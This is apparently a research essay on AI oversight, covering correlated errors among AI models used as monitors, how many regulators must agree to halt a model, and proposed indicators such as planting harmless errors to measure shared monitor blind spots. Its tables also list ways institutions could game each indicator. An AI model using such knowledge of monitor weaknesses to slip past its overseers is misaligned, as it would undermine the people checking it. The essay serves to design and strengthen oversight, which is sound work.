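*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. This figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters tossed separate coins to choose between 40% and 60%, for events that happen half the time, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96 even though their forecasts were unrelated. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters and found none, but the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

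The choice of baseline matters for the multiple-choice results too. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the same kind of data and allowed for some questions being harder than others. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed. But they had to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong, so a blind spot shared by all the models would look like a hard question. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is correct.

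For oversight, why monitors miss the same errors matters less than how often they do. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous errors, 1% will get past both if their misses are independent, and 10% if they miss the same ones. In the second case, the second monitor catches nothing the first would miss, whether because the two were trained similarly or because the errors are hard for anyone to spot.

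People can at least choose monitors that differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, started from the ecological idea of response diversity. They used a compression program to measure how many patterns the texts of 38 models had in common. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared errors and the most different pairs 0.086, about half. This is only an association, and different models can still fail together for outside reasons. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives the example of reviewers that all rely on the same corrupted search index.

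### Errors that nobody can undo

Extinct species do not come back, and Kulveit and colleagues think a loss of human influence could be just as permanent. We may therefore learn little about the mistakes that matter most from a government's record of repairing reversible ones. An indicator that measures the time until repair is undefined for an error that nobody can repair.

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that for rare catastrophes, the inability to learn from experience is the best reason to take precautions. For such risks, researchers could measure the time from a credible warning to a precaution, including for near misses, which are more common than catastrophes. But a government could score perfectly on this measure by halting everything at the first rumor, and Wiener warns that precautions can themselves create catastrophic risks. Researchers would therefore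 also have to record how much each precaution cost and whether the warning was sound, though its soundness may be impossible to know if the precaution worked.

### One AI regulator or many?

Several recent works favor polycentric governance of AI. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) argues that developers, the organizations that use AI, regulators and the public should share oversight, so that it does not depend on a single fragile layer. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that central planners tend to suppress local knowledge. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) predicts that overlapping jurisdictions will find workable rules faster and be harder for powerful interests to capture. These claims are mostly theoretical, and *From Firms to Computation* calls for standard metrics to compare institutions.

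There are also good arguments for centralization. Stern notes that companies and lower levels of government can leave others to bear the harm from their actions, so protecting everyone may require restricting the autonomy of these companies and governments. Australia's planned AI safety regulator would concentrate some authority within one country. A world regulator is much less likely because governments are unlikely to give up the powers it would need. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) takes a middle position in which countries coordinate on existential risks and basic rights but otherwise experiment with different rules.

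The number of regulators matters less than how many of them have to agree. Suppose five regulators judge AI models independently. Each recognizes a dangerous model 60% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 10% of the time:

| | Any one can halt a model | All five must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model halted | 99% | 8% |
| Safe model halted | 41% | 0.001% |

Both arrangements are polycentric, but the first is far too cautious and the second is nearly useless against danger. If all five regulators used the same AI system to evaluate models and always reached the same verdict, the numbers would be 60% and 10% under either rule, no better than with one regulator. I would therefore want several independent monitors and one authority that can order a short halt when any one of them raises an alarm, with a quick review to limit the harm from false alarms.

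### Five candidate indicators

I synthesized the following indicators from the cases, and nobody has tested them as a set. They are meant for companies and public agencies, because there are enough of those to compare.

| Indicator | Observable measure | Support in the cases | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from error to remedy | Days to detection, disclosure and remedy | Indirect: slow responses hurt fisheries, but nobody compared fast and slow institutions | Search less, or declare the problem solved early |
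| Independence of monitors | Who pays and can dismiss them, what they can inspect, whether they can publish | The best for institutions: accountable monitors in the commons | Hire outsiders but control what they see |
| Correlation of failures | Share of known errors that every monitor misses | Strong for ecosystems, little for institutions | Test only with easy errors |
| Power to reverse decisions | Share of important AI systems that staff have switched off in a drill, and how well they managed without them | Suggestive: Goulburn-Broken and Maine's lobster coast found it hard to change course | Hold drills only for systems that nobody needs |
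| Who can contest decisions | Share of complaints that change a decision, and the time this takes, for each affected group | Moderate: participation in the commons, delayed relief in New Orleans | Grant trivial complaints, or define "affected" narrowly |

The first and third indicators require knowing about errors that monitors missed. One way to learn about these is to plant harmless errors. Suppose an evaluator plants 50, of which one monitor finds 40 and another finds 35. If the monitors fail independently, they should miss about 3 of the same errors (20% of 30% of 50). If they miss 8 of the same errors, they share a weakness. The evaluator should report the number that both missed as well as the correlation between their misses, because a company could lower the correlation by hiring an incompetent monitor who misses errors at random. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, which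 is difficult for kinds of error that nobody has thought of yet.

Independence needs some adjustment for AI. The users of a commons suffer if it fails, but most people an AI system could harm work for neither its developer nor its customers. A monitor who answers only to the developer and its customers may have little reason to protect everyone else.

A drill is better evidence than a legal right that a decision can be reversed. A hospital may be free to stop using an AI system that schedules its nurses, but after five years it may have nobody left who can do the job by hand. For slower forms of dependence, such as an economy built around AI, no drill is realistic, and researchers would have to fall back on signs like the range of alternatives people still use.

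Swiss villages that required unanimous consent adjusted more slowly, so more power to contest decisions isn't always better. The indicator should record whether affected people can get a fair review, not whether each has a veto.

As a first test, researchers could score thirty companies and agencies on the indicators now and wait for their next serious errors. People who haven't seen the scores would time the responses and judge the remedies. If the scores predict the speed and quality of the responses no better than an organization's size and budget do, the indicators have failed this test.
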